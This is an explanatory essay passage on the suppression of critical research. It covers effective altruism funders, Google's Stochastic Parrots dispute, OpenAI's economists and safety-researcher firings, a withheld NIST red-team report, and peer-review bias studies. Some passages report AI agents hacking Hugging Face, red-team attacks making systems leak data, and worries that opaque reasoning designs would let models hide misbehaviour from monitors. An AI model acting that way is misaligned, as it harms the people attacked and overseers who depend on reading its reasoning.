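Several people who controlled grants answered Cremer directly. William MacAskill apologised for what she had been through and offered to fund detailed criticism of effective altruism and longtermism. Another grant-maker wrote that such a paper "wouldn't count as a black mark" against the authors or their institutions. A third said whoever had warned the authors did not speak for Open Philanthropy. These assurances were easy to give and came too late to help with the paper's first 27 versions. But they were public, so anyone who later lost a grant over a critical paper could quote them.

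A commenter who disclosed that they were about to start work at Open Philanthropy argued that the scholars' fears were unfounded. FHI, where Cremer worked, had received a steady series of grants from the foundation, and the commenter found it inconceivable that one paper would end them. CSER did not appear in the foundation's database, so it had no such funding to lose. These facts are only partly reassuring, because FHI's grants came before the paper and so do not show how the foundation reacts to criticism, and CSER's lack of grants could have many explanations.

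Cremer largely agreed about Open Philanthropy. She had asked the senior scholars for evidence and found their answers unconvincing, and her own dealings with the foundation suggested that it would not retaliate. She was concerned that people with influence over junior researchers' jobs and funding had acted as if the foundation would. Neither she nor her critics claimed that a funder had threatened anyone.

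Other readers said the paper met resistance because it was poor. The most detailed of these critics, who used the name Rubi, thought it covered too much and asserted more than it argued. Rubi added that a field that withholds money from good criticism is in a terrible state, but that a funder may properly refuse to fund bad criticism. Another commenter pointed out in reply that, in practice, the funder has to judge the quality of work that attacks the funder's own beliefs.

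Michael Plant, a philosopher who works on measuring happiness, described a similar difficulty in the same discussion. About once a year since 2015, he had urged GiveWell, a charity evaluator close to Open Philanthropy, to take mental health and reported happiness seriously, and he felt that its staff treated him as a crank. A researcher at Open Philanthropy had already written in the discussion that he investigated the subject in 2015 and dropped it because he found the studies weak. The researcher had put some interview notes online but never a full explanation, so Plant could not easily tell whether the subject had been rejected on its merits or neglected. Plant said it would have helped to know where they disagreed.

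### The pluralism statement and the anthology

Cremer wanted the movement to break up its big funding bodies, protect whistle-blowers and pay for critical work. A sympathetic reader asked how anyone could break up a private foundation. Cremer later wrote that members of the movement had been kind to her since publication and seemed more aware of the risk of self-censorship. Others still felt unsafe, and in February 2023 a poster on the same forum asked why critics within the movement had to use pseudonyms.

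That May, FHI and CSER held a joint workshop on pluralism. Eighteen researchers then signed a *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* (Futerman and colleagues, 2023), which cites Cremer and Kemp's paper. The signatories argued that the evidence was too thin to justify relying on a single approach, and that the power to support research should not lie with "a few actors and funders". They included Anders Sandberg of FHI and David Thorstad, but not Cremer or Kemp, so the concern had spread beyond the two of them. The signatories promised to change their own field, but signing gave them no control over Open Philanthropy's money.

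Some readers were sceptical of the statement. One wanted a list of the neglected approaches instead of general praise for diversity. Another suspected that the signatories wanted more left-wing environmentalists, and doubted that they would welcome supporters of Donald Trump. Gideon Futerman, who had coordinated the statement, called this a baseless accusation of bad faith. A commenter familiar with CSER said that its most vocal dissenters already drowned out quieter ones, and that more pluralism might not help people who are bad at asserting themselves.

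In 2024 Open Book Publishers brought out the anthology containing Cremer and Kemp's paper. Academic editors evidently thought the argument worth reprinting, but this does not settle the objections, because the paper still contains the passages on weather modification and on democracies and war. It also still says that Bostrom "argues for" extreme surveillance. Readers had called this unfair, because he was describing what might be necessary if some future technology made the destruction of civilisation very likely, and he discussed the dangers of surveillance at length. Cremer had answered that Bostrom published the idea in a policy journal with a box of policy implications, so readers could easily take it as advice.

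Cremer and Kemp's complaint that the field rarely asked how to stop dangerous technologies has held up best. When the paper came out, one reader objected that people in the movement regularly proposed halting AI development, and another asked whether any of those proposals were public. By late 2026, slowing or stopping the most advanced systems had become a common position among AI researchers. Few people would now call the question eccentric, though nothing suggests that Cremer and Kemp caused the change.

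## Employers' control over research on AI harms at Google and OpenAI

Cremer and Kemp could post their paper online without asking anyone's permission, but researchers at technology companies rarely can. Their employer checks a paper before they send it to a journal or conference, and may refuse permission or ask for changes. Few people would call this pre-publication review suppression when it stops a paper from giving away a trade secret, spoiling a patent application or exposing customers' personal data. But managers, lawyers and press officers also get to see an embarrassing finding before any outside specialist does.

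Pre-publication review matters in AI because companies do so much of the research. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson (2023) found in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* that about 70 per cent of new PhDs in AI took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004, and that companies built 96 per cent of the largest models in 2021. Academics can test a finished product, but they usually can't see its training data or the company's records of what went wrong.

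Peer review cannot correct for research that a company withholds. Suppose a company's researchers finish 20 sound papers, ten favourable to its products and ten unfavourable. If the company approves nine of the favourable papers and five of the others for publication, 64 per cent of the published papers are favourable, compared with half of those written. Referees could judge all 14 correctly without noticing the skew, because they never see the other six.

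An employer can block a finding, have it altered, or punish someone for telling outsiders about it. Outsiders usually don't learn of a blocked finding unless an insider talks. Anyone who obtains an early draft of an altered paper can compare it with the published version. Dismissals tend to become public quickly, but employers seldom disclose their full reasons.

### The Stochastic Parrots paper

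In 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team. Gebru had become well known two years earlier for a study with Joy Buolamwini that tested other companies' commercial software for guessing a person's sex from a photograph. The software misclassified up to 35 per cent of darker-skinned women but less than 1 per cent of lighter-skinned men.

Gebru's next well-known paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, was closer to her employer's business. She wrote it with Mitchell, the linguist Emily Bender and several others. It was about large language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text to predict missing words or the next word. Google was already using one, called BERT, in its search engine.

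Most of the paper reviewed other people's research. It cited an estimate by Emma Strubell and colleagues that developing one model, including an automated search for the best design, had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about five tonnes a year for an average person. It also argued that text from the internet overrepresents some people's views. OpenAI had collected training data for its GPT-2 model from pages that Reddit users linked to, and a survey had found that 67 per cent of American Reddit users were men and 64 per cent were under 30. Nobody could properly check a collection that large for abuse or prejudice.

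"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" takes its title from its argument that a language model strings words together according to how often they occur together, without reference to what they mean. The paper warned that people read meaning into the fluent result and may trust it too much. One of its examples was a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested in 2017 after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". It recommended that developers weigh the environmental and financial costs before building a model and spend more on selecting and documenting its data.

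The evidence about biased data was good, and other researchers had reached similar conclusions. The argument about meaning rested more on the philosophical view that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text refers to.

### Google's demand to withdraw the paper

Gebru submitted the paper for internal review in October 2020, and a manager approved it. In November Megan Kacholia, a Google vice-president, told her to withdraw it or remove the names of Google's employees. Gebru asked who had objected and why. She later complained to colleagues that she had received the criticism through a confidential document that her manager could read to her.

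Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, gave his reasons in an email to staff after she had gone. He wrote that the authors had submitted the paper a day before the conference's deadline, although Google required two weeks for review. He also said they had ignored research showing that newer models used much less energy, as well as recent work on reducing bias.

Dean's points about missing research are the kind that referees make, and the one about energy had some substance. In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), David Patterson, Dean and colleagues calculated that the 284-tonne estimate was 88 times too high for the equipment and methods Google had used. But referees normally ask for a correction when they find an outdated number, and Google was well placed to supply a better one because the search behind the estimate was its own.

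Google's offer to let the paper go ahead without the names of Google employees also fits badly with a concern for quality, since removing authors protects the company's reputation but does not improve a literature review. An employer may reasonably want to keep its name off work it considers weak, but then it has to explain why it permits other work of the same standard.

Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, wrote that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive disclosures, never for the quality of the literature review. Members of Gebru's team said that nearly half of Google's papers entered internal review with a day's notice or less. Both claims came from people who supported Gebru, but many colleagues could have contradicted them because they concerned routine practice. If they were right, Google enforced a rule against Gebru's paper that it usually ignored.

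Outside referees accepted the paper for a leading conference on fairness in computing, which published it in March 2021. Mitchell appeared on it as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". According to a note, seven authors had done the work and their employer had required some of them to remove their names. Google had failed to block the findings, but it had denied several researchers credit for them.

### Whether Gebru resigned

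Gebru replied that she would take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and agreed on a better process for future papers. Otherwise, she said, she would arrange a date to leave. She also wrote to an internal mailing list for women and their allies, advising them to stop working on diversity documents because these changed nothing.

On 2 December 2020 Google replied that it would not meet Gebru's conditions and accepted her resignation with immediate effect, because parts of the message to the mailing list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her. She had offered to discuss a leaving date, which is different from resigning immediately. Google was entitled to refuse her terms, but it decided when she left, and the reason it gave for making her departure immediate was her conduct, not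 the paper.

Mitchell then used a program to search her work email for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google locked her account in January 2021 and fired her in February. It said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Most employers would treat that as serious misconduct. But Google has not released the evidence, so outsiders cannot tell how sensitive the documents were or whether Google would have fired someone who copied them for another purpose.

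On the day Google dismissed Mitchell, Dean said the company should have handled Gebru's departure with more sensitivity, and he announced new procedures for when senior staff leave. Google did not publish its internal inquiry. On the available evidence, the order to withdraw the paper looks more like suppression than a quality check, because Google applied its rule unevenly and asked for removal instead of revision. The two departures are harder to classify, since both women had given Google reasons beyond the paper to part with them.

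*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* has since become one of the most cited papers on the risks of language models, and Google's treatment of it probably brought it many extra readers. Its warnings about biased data and misplaced trust are now commonplace, but later research has challenged its description of language models as parrots. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They found that the model had developed an internal record of the board, and when they altered this record, its next moves changed accordingly. A system trained only on sequences can therefore learn something about what they describe, at least in a simple game. Researchers still disagree about how far this applies to ordinary language.

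### Changes to other Google papers

Three weeks after Gebru's departure, Reuters reported that Google had added a "sensitive topics" review earlier that year. Researchers had to consult its legal, policy and public-relations teams before studying subjects such as face analysis or the classification of people by race, sex or politics. Reuters relied on internal documents and eight current and former employees, so its report is better evidence than one person's complaint.

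According to the documents, a draft about recommendation systems, the software that chooses what people see on sites such as YouTube, had expressed concern about disinformation, discrimination and political polarisation. A senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but not to hide from the real challenges. The published version instead said that such systems could promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content. It did not credit Google's researchers, and Reuters could not establish why.

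Another paper showed that language models can reproduce private data and copyrighted text from their training material. After company reviews, the researchers removed a discussion of how this might break copyright or European privacy law but kept the technical result. Google had a fair reason for that change, because computer scientists are not experts on privacy law and a plaintiff could quote their guesses in court. The change to the recommendation paper, which turned a list of dangers into a list of benefits, is harder to justify, because readers of the published version would come away with a different view of the technology and no sign that anyone had intervened.

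Later restrictions at Google had more to do with competition. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, had imposed a six-month delay on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One employee said that the laboratory had blocked a paper that made Google's Gemini model look worse than its rivals, and had also blocked one on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT for fear of seeming hostile. If both accounts are accurate, a preference for good news about Google does not by itself explain the laboratory's decisions.

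### OpenAI's economists

In 2023 OpenAI published an uncomfortable forecast about jobs. *GPTs are GPTs*, by three of its researchers and an academic, estimated that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80 per cent of American workers. One of the OpenAI researchers, Pamela Mishkin, later left the company and has criticised its treatment of researchers.

By 2024 other staff were complaining about limits on publication. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left that April, told Fortune (2024) about a "chilling effect" on research into the risks of AGI. In October Miles Brundage, who led a team on readiness for AGI, also left after difficulties over what he could publish. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was disbanding his team and moving its economists under a new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. It also reported that chief executive Sam Altman had once rebuked a board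 member, Helen Toner, for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticised the company.

Tom Cunningham, one of the economists, left in September 2025. That December, the magazine Wired published an investigation, whose opening appears in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. Four unnamed people told Wired that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's possible economic harms and that this had contributed to at least two departures from the team. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, Cunningham wrote to colleagues in a farewell message of a tension between rigorous analysis and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm".

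Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied in a memo to staff that the company should avoid hard subjects. He argued that because OpenAI was putting AI into the world, people expected it to "take agency for the outcomes", and he wanted it to build solutions. Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* reproduces part of the memo. OpenAI told Wired that it had only broadened the scope of its economists' work.

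Kwon's memo can be read innocently. A company may decide to fund work on retraining instead of another forecast of job losses, which would be neglect at most, since outsiders can make their own forecasts. It would be suppression if the researchers had finished a sound study and OpenAI had held it back because it might make readers dislike AI. The quoted parts of the memo are consistent with either policy, and both would frustrate an economist who wanted to publish bad news.

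The main weakness in the complaint is that no one has publicly identified a blocked paper, so we do not know what the economists had concluded, how good their evidence was, or whether later events have supported them. We also do not know whether Wired's four sources had heard about separate incidents or the same one. Cunningham's message is stronger evidence because he put his name to it inside the company, but it describes only general pressure.

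The work OpenAI did release allows some comparison. In the month Cunningham left, he, Chatterji and others published a large study of how people use ChatGPT, which presented the chatbot's practical value for work and daily life. *GPTs are GPTs* shows that OpenAI had earlier been willing to publish less comfortable results. Either a change in policy between 2023 and 2025 or a change in what the team chose to study would fit these facts. Only OpenAI has a list of proposed papers and the decisions on each, which would settle the matter.

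### An unpublished government report

Governments can also withhold findings. In October 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took part in a two-day red-teaming exercise, in which several dozen researchers tried to make AI systems misbehave. Wired reported in August 2025 that they had found 139 new ways to do so, including ways to make the systems leak personal data, and had exposed gaps in NIST's guidance on AI risk. NIST prepared a report on the exercise but never released it.

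People familiar with the work told Wired that NIST had held back several AI documents for fear of clashing with Donald Trump's incoming administration. One said that publishing had already become difficult under Joe Biden. If they are right, officials blocked the report because they expected a political objection that nobody had yet made. Whatever the motive, the delay did harm, because companies could have used the results to fix their products and NIST was responsible for correcting the gaps in the guidance.

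### The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers

OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, became public on 1 October 2026. No one disputes that they had publicly disagreed with the company. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the blogger thezvi quotes recent posts in which Balesni put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10 per cent and Wang warned against racing to build AI that improves itself. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very glad to be allowed to say so.

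Their main technical concern was a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that many recent systems write out before they answer. People can read it to see whether a system is planning something it shouldn't. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper urging developers to keep this reasoning readable, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. New designs could let models do more of their reasoning internally, in numbers that nobody can read. Those designs might be more capable, which gives every company a reason to adopt them before its rivals do.

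There is fairly strong evidence for the warning that people would find it harder to catch opaque models misbehaving. OpenAI's own investigators used chains of thought to work out how its agents had hacked Hugging Face that July. The warning did not depend on proving that opaque models would behave worse.

The researchers had also worked with outsiders. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, examined the Hugging Face attack with OpenAI's permission, and Korbak was its technical contact. METR hired Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, to help read the records. Greenblatt had separately drafted a proposal that companies should avoid opaque designs. Balesni says he sent Greenblatt a similar proposal of his own, with company secrets removed, after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it.

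On 1 September the news site The Information described a technique that made OpenAI's latest model, Astra, reveal less of its reasoning. OpenAI opened an inquiry into the leak. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* investigation carried by Hindustan Times, reports that security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had set their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to delete automatically. A week later OpenAI called the researchers to separate meetings at the same hour and fired them.

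### What each side said

In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the three say they were given different reasons for being fired. Balesni says OpenAI told him in his exit call that he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations. Korbak says the only reason he heard was how he had communicated with METR, and that he was given no details and nothing in writing. Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. She had once needed that access for her work and says she had tried to have it removed.

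The three researchers published a letter to OpenAI's leaders on 8 October. They asked the company to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, to let its researchers continue talking to outside specialists, with clear rules for those contacts, and to keep its promise to admit outside auditors. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* adds that they denied being The Information's source and said board members and senior executives had known of their outside discussions.

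OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a statement that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reprints. They wrote that an investigation had found breaches of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They denied that the firings were about safety concerns, and agreed that the industry should keep its models monitorable. OpenAI also told NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, that the three researchers had broken its policies more than once.

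OpenAI's agreement with the recommendations is some evidence that it did not object to their conclusion, though approving of a principle requires little sacrifice. A binding promise to avoid a more powerful design would put the company at a serious disadvantage if competitors refused to make it. Balesni had been pressing for a binding agreement of this kind inside OpenAI, but the statement does not commit the company to one.

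### What outsiders can check

Both sides agree that the phone searches and Signal chats took place. OpenAI told the *Journal* that it had not approved Signal for such conversations, but that using the app was not the only reason for the firings. Korbak replied that disappearing messages are a basic security precaution throughout Silicon Valley. He may be right, but because the messages were deleted, no one can now use them to check whether the researchers kept OpenAI's secrets. Greenblatt denies passing confidential information to reporters, and all three say they never shared it with anyone outside the company.

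OpenAI had an interest in stopping leaks about its designs. Its competitor Anthropic told staff not to share model architectures even when it gave METR "employee-like access" that October. In 2024, OpenAI had already dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, as Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported at the time. Aschenbrenner says the allegation against him was also a pretext, because he had raised security concerns with the board. These two disputes could mean that OpenAI uses leak investigations against critics, or that a company with valuable secrets often investigates leaks.

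Wang's case is the least explained. In its first statement, OpenAI accused the three of breaking rules on "accessing and handling" sensitive information, but a spokeswoman later told the *Journal* that the company had no problem with Wang's access itself. Wang says she opened a sensitive message by mistake, reported it immediately and told nobody else what it said. If nothing else happened, dismissal was a very harsh response. OpenAI says there was more, but has not described it.

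Martin's double standard test gives no clear answer. According to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of 'chilling' safety efforts*, the three claim that nearly 400 OpenAI employees signed the July petition for slower development. OpenAI could have fired hundreds of others if it had wanted to punish that opinion alone, but probably few of them were as closely involved with outside auditors. The test depends on whether staff who discussed confidential work on unapproved apps for other reasons, such as recruiting or business deals, kept their jobs. OpenAI has released no information about such cases.

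The firings came about a month after both METR's critical report and a damaging leak. The timing therefore counts in the researchers' favour by Martin's standard, but it supports OpenAI's account equally well. Outsiders cannot yet judge whether the penalty for the alleged disclosure was fair. OpenAI has not described the disclosure even in general terms, though it could probably do so without revealing a secret.

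After the *Journal*'s investigation appeared, Balesni wrote that part of him wished for a less sinister explanation, a badly run inquiry mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Even a mistake like that could silence people. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to speak to outsiders or raise safety concerns. Korbak has a stake in the dispute, but employees who don't know which conversation got three colleagues fired have good reason to avoid all such conversations.

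### Outside assessors and OpenAI's control over their findings

Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Altman about the dismissals on 29 October, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*. They asked OpenAI to say by 13 November what the researchers had shared, with whom, and whether it had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. Their letter also cites a *New York Times* report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast to ship the models on time.

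On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, to assess its models from inside the company. California sued OpenAI the same week. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accusing the company of an internal culture that puts growth ahead of safety. His accusation is untested, but a lawsuit may bring out internal records that a company would not publish voluntarily.

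The agreements extend pre-publication review to people who do not work for the company. OpenAI had already used such a power in 2025, when its communications and legal team had to approve METR's evaluation of GPT-5. METR disclosed this at the top of the evaluation and said that no other report on its website had required such approval. In October 2026, METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of METR's findings from a trial of the company's safety monitoring.

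Apollo, which is checking whether models might secretly work against their developers, negotiated better terms, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo may tell readers how the cuts affect its conclusions. It may not publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. These terms make an altered report easier to recognise, but OpenAI still decides what counts as confidential. Transluce may not publish results about models that only OpenAI uses.

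Altman had promised in September that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, who objected that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages and only two seemed free to talk to employees. Apollo's staff can speak freely only with people on an approved list, though they may ask OpenAI to add others. OpenAI called this a first step and said that no standards for such assessments existed yet. Korbak thought the company was quietly abandoning Altman's promise.

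By early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, had also complained in writing that OpenAI was not giving assessors the access it had promised and was treating the assessment as covering only part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the company's initial offer, that Apollo could ask for more, and that assessors could already examine OpenAI's largest training run so far. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), neither man named a specific request that OpenAI had refused. Nightingale expects Apollo to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

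## What studies of peer review and self-censorship show

Publicised disputes overrepresent cases involving dismissals or prominent people, as Martin acknowledged, so they can't show how often institutions reject sound work because they dislike its conclusion. Since the 1970s, researchers have tried to measure problems in peer review by sending fictitious manuscripts to referees, giving the same paper to two committees, and tracing what became of rejected work. They mostly studied medicine, psychology and ordinary machine-learning papers, so their results apply to warnings about technology only by analogy.

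### Referees and unwelcome results

In *Publication Prejudices* (1977), the psychologist Michael Mahoney tested whether referees judge a method by its result. He wrote up a fictitious experiment on whether children lose interest in an activity once adults stop rewarding them for it. Behaviourist psychologists, who recommended such rewards for classrooms, almost unanimously denied that this happens. Mahoney invited 75 referees from a leading behaviourist journal to review the paper, and 67 did. All of them read the same introduction and method, which one of the journal's associate editors had approved. To reverse the result, Mahoney swapped two sets of data and the labels on two curves in a graph.

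The referees rated the paper on a scale from 0 to 6. A third group saw no results at all.

| Average rating | Results supported behaviourism | Results contradicted it | No results shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of the topic | 5.2 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| Method | 4.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Scientific contribution | 4.3 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| Recommendation to publish | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 |

Mahoney also accidentally wrote that he had divided eight children into groups of three, which is impossible, while his table showed twelve. Only 3 of the 12 referees who read the welcome result noticed the mistake, compared with 10 of the 14 who read the unwelcome one.

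That accident may be the most useful part of the study for judging a rejected warning. The mistake was real, and the referees who reported it were right to do so. But a rejection can be biased even when all of a referee's objections are correct, if the same referee would have overlooked those faults in a paper with a welcome result. Papert's list of Dreyfus's errors is limited as evidence of fair treatment, because we can't tell from it how many errors he would have found in an enthusiast's paper.

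The referees were partly justified, since a result that contradicts many earlier ones should be checked more closely for flaws, though this is no reason to stop checking when the result is welcome. The experiment was small, with 12 to 14 referees in each group, and covered one school of psychology on a subject its members felt strongly about. The difference in method ratings barely reached statistical significance.

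Two other groups of referees read ambiguous results, which the discussion section interpreted as supporting behaviourism for one group and as contradicting it for the other. Both groups usually recommended rejection, and the interpretation made no clear difference. These referees evidently disliked unclear evidence at least as much as unwelcome evidence. The same preference would make it harder to publish warnings about a technology that does not exist yet, because the evidence for them is nearly always unclear.

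Referees may also prefer striking results to dull ones, whichever theory they hold themselves. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary by an association of science editors, describes a trial in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals each read one of two versions of a medical study, one reporting that the treatments differed in their effects and the other reporting no difference. Reviewers were more likely to recommend the version that reported a difference. They also rated its methods higher, although the methods were the same, and found more errors in the version that reported no difference.

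This preference is probably weaker than the trial suggests. Discover's *Do peer reviewers prefer significant results* reports on a later preregistered field experiment that found a modest effect. Studies of actual submissions to one of the two orthopaedic journals found no sign that its editors favoured positive results. But authors may submit only their best negative results, so equal acceptance rates could hide some bias.

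A preference for striking results would often help people who warn of danger. Catching an AI model deceiving its users is a positive result, but referees may think a study that looks for deception and finds none is too dull to publish. This preference could therefore counteract the bias Mahoney found, and these experiments don't show which would be stronger.

### How much of a rejection is chance

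Referees also disagree a great deal. Those in Mahoney's study on average expected an agreement coefficient of 0.69 for their ratings of the method, but the actual figure was 0.03, which is almost no agreement.

NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference, has twice measured how often its review committees disagree. In 2014 its programme chairs gave about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report that the committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 26 per cent. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, but only 22 papers, about half of each committee's total, were accepted by both. Because so few papers were accepted, that share is uncertain, and Cortes and Lawrence put the true figure between 38 per cent and a little over 60 per cent.

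Cortes and Lawrence also estimated how much of a score is personal opinion. They treated each score as the sum of the quality that all reviewers see in the paper, the reviewer's general harshness, and that reviewer's own opinion of the paper. The shared quality had a variance of 1.28 and the personal opinion 1.27, so about half of the variation in scores, after correcting for harshness, came from opinions that other reviewers did not share.

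The 2021 experiment was larger. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, duplicated 882 papers without telling the committees, which disagreed on 203 of them, or 23 per cent. The committees accepted 22.7 per cent of the papers on average. Had they done so at random, they would have disagreed on

2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 35.1 per cent.

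The real committees did better than that, but they were closer to random choice than to perfect agreement. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. A paper that one committee rejected had a 14.9 per cent chance of being accepted by the other. If that rate held for the whole conference, a second set of committees would have accepted roughly a thousand of the papers that NeurIPS turned down that year.

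When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the people in charge of the disputed papers what had happened, 48 per cent of the answers were that the paper could have gone either way. But in 24 cases each committee was unanimous, and the two reached opposite decisions. Sometimes one committee found a serious fault, such as an incorrect proof, that the other missed.

Because chance plays such a large part, one rejection is very weak evidence of prejudice. Suppose reviewers accept 25 per cent of ordinary papers, and prejudice cuts this to 15 per cent for papers with a particular conclusion. Prejudiced reviewers then reject such a paper 85 per cent of the time and fair ones 75 per cent, so a rejection is only 1.13 times as likely from prejudiced reviewers. Ten rejections in a row, each of a separate paper, would raise the ratio only to about 3.5. A prejudice of this size would seriously damage a line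 of research, but no single author could prove it existed.

An author's sense that a rejection was unjust is also weak evidence of suppression. In 2021 the typical author gave their paper a 70 per cent chance of acceptance, but only about a quarter of papers were accepted. Authors who had one paper accepted and another rejected thought the rejected one was better about a third of the time, and co-authors disagreed about how to rank their joint papers about as often.

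Cortes and Lawrence point out that randomness in reviewing helps unusual papers. If reviewers make different mistakes rather than the same ones, no type of paper loses every time. For example, a paper that one committee in three would accept has a 70 per cent chance of being accepted within three attempts. They traced 427 of the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 to other publications. Repeated rejection by different journals is therefore more informative than a single refusal, but it could mean either that referees share a prejudice or that the paper is bad.

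### New ideas and specialist judges

Many warnings about technology are new as well as unwelcome, and novelty may itself be a handicap. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) studied this in a real grant competition at an American medical school. They recruited 142 researchers, who each scored 15 proposals chosen at random from 150, for a total of 2,130 scores. The evaluators did not know who had written a proposal or who else was judging it.

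In a study by Boudreau and colleagues, evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. The closest and most distant evaluators differed by about 1.1 points on a ten-point scale, and because proposals were assigned at random, closeness probably caused the difference. The researchers also looked for signs that evaluators were protecting their own interests. Evaluators doing so might be hardest on proposals that were both close to their work and highly original, since these would be the most threatening competitors, but the study didn't find this pattern. The researchers think specialists simply notice more faults.

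The most novel proposals also scored lower, by a similar amount, although a little novelty raised scores. This evidence is weaker because experimenters cannot assign novelty at random. Boudreau and colleagues believe that evaluators misjudge ideas far from what they know, but could not rule out that very novel projects really are less promising. If they are right, adding more evaluators would not solve the problem, because the new evaluators would tend to make the same mistake.

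A specialist can review a paper harshly without trying to suppress its conclusion. Hermann Nicolai, the physicist who dismissed Rössler's paper on black holes, was an expert in the theory that Rössler had used. Radically new arguments probably start at a disadvantage, whether they raise a warning or claim that a popular warning is baseless.

The medical evaluators worked alone on anonymous proposals, with little to gain or lose. Boudreau and colleagues cite a study by Li of committees at the US National Institutes of Health, which knew the applicants' names and discussed the proposals together, as most grant panels do. Li found that these committees favoured applicants who had cited the committee's members.

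### What became of rejected papers

Another way to test reviewers is to track what happened to the work they rejected. Siler, Lee and Bero (2014), in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals. The journals accepted 62 and rejected 946, of which 757 were later published elsewhere. On the whole the editors and referees chose well, and the papers that referees liked better generally received more citations. But the journals had rejected the 14 manuscripts that went on to receive the most citations, 12 of them without sending them to referees.

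The rejection of those 14 papers is less damning than it sounds. Of the 819 manuscripts that were eventually published, the three journals had accepted 62. If they had picked those 62 at random, they would have expected to accept about one of the top 14, and would have missed them all about a third of the time. The result suggests that editors were bad at spotting the most influential papers, but it doesn't show that they were hostile to them. A medical journal may also turn down an excellent paper because it would not interest doctors.

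Rejected papers are mostly cited less than accepted ones. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* found that, in 93 per cent of the journals studied, papers previously rejected by another journal usually received fewer citations than the publishing journal's median paper. *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* examined one journal of social simulation. Articles it published averaged 34 citations, while those it rejected averaged 14 if they were published in another journal. Clancy's *What does peer review know?* describes similar evidence from economics, where even among rejected papers, those with better reviews later received more citations.

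Cortes and Lawrence found that reviewers' scores for papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2014 had no relation to how often people cited those papers over the next seven years. For rejected papers, they found a weak correlation of 0.22. They concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. One rejected paper has more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

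These studies measure influence, and a false warning can be influential because many people cite it to refute it. Still, the results are consistent with the assumption that reviewers reject weak work more often than good work, so a rejection is not evidence that a paper is good.

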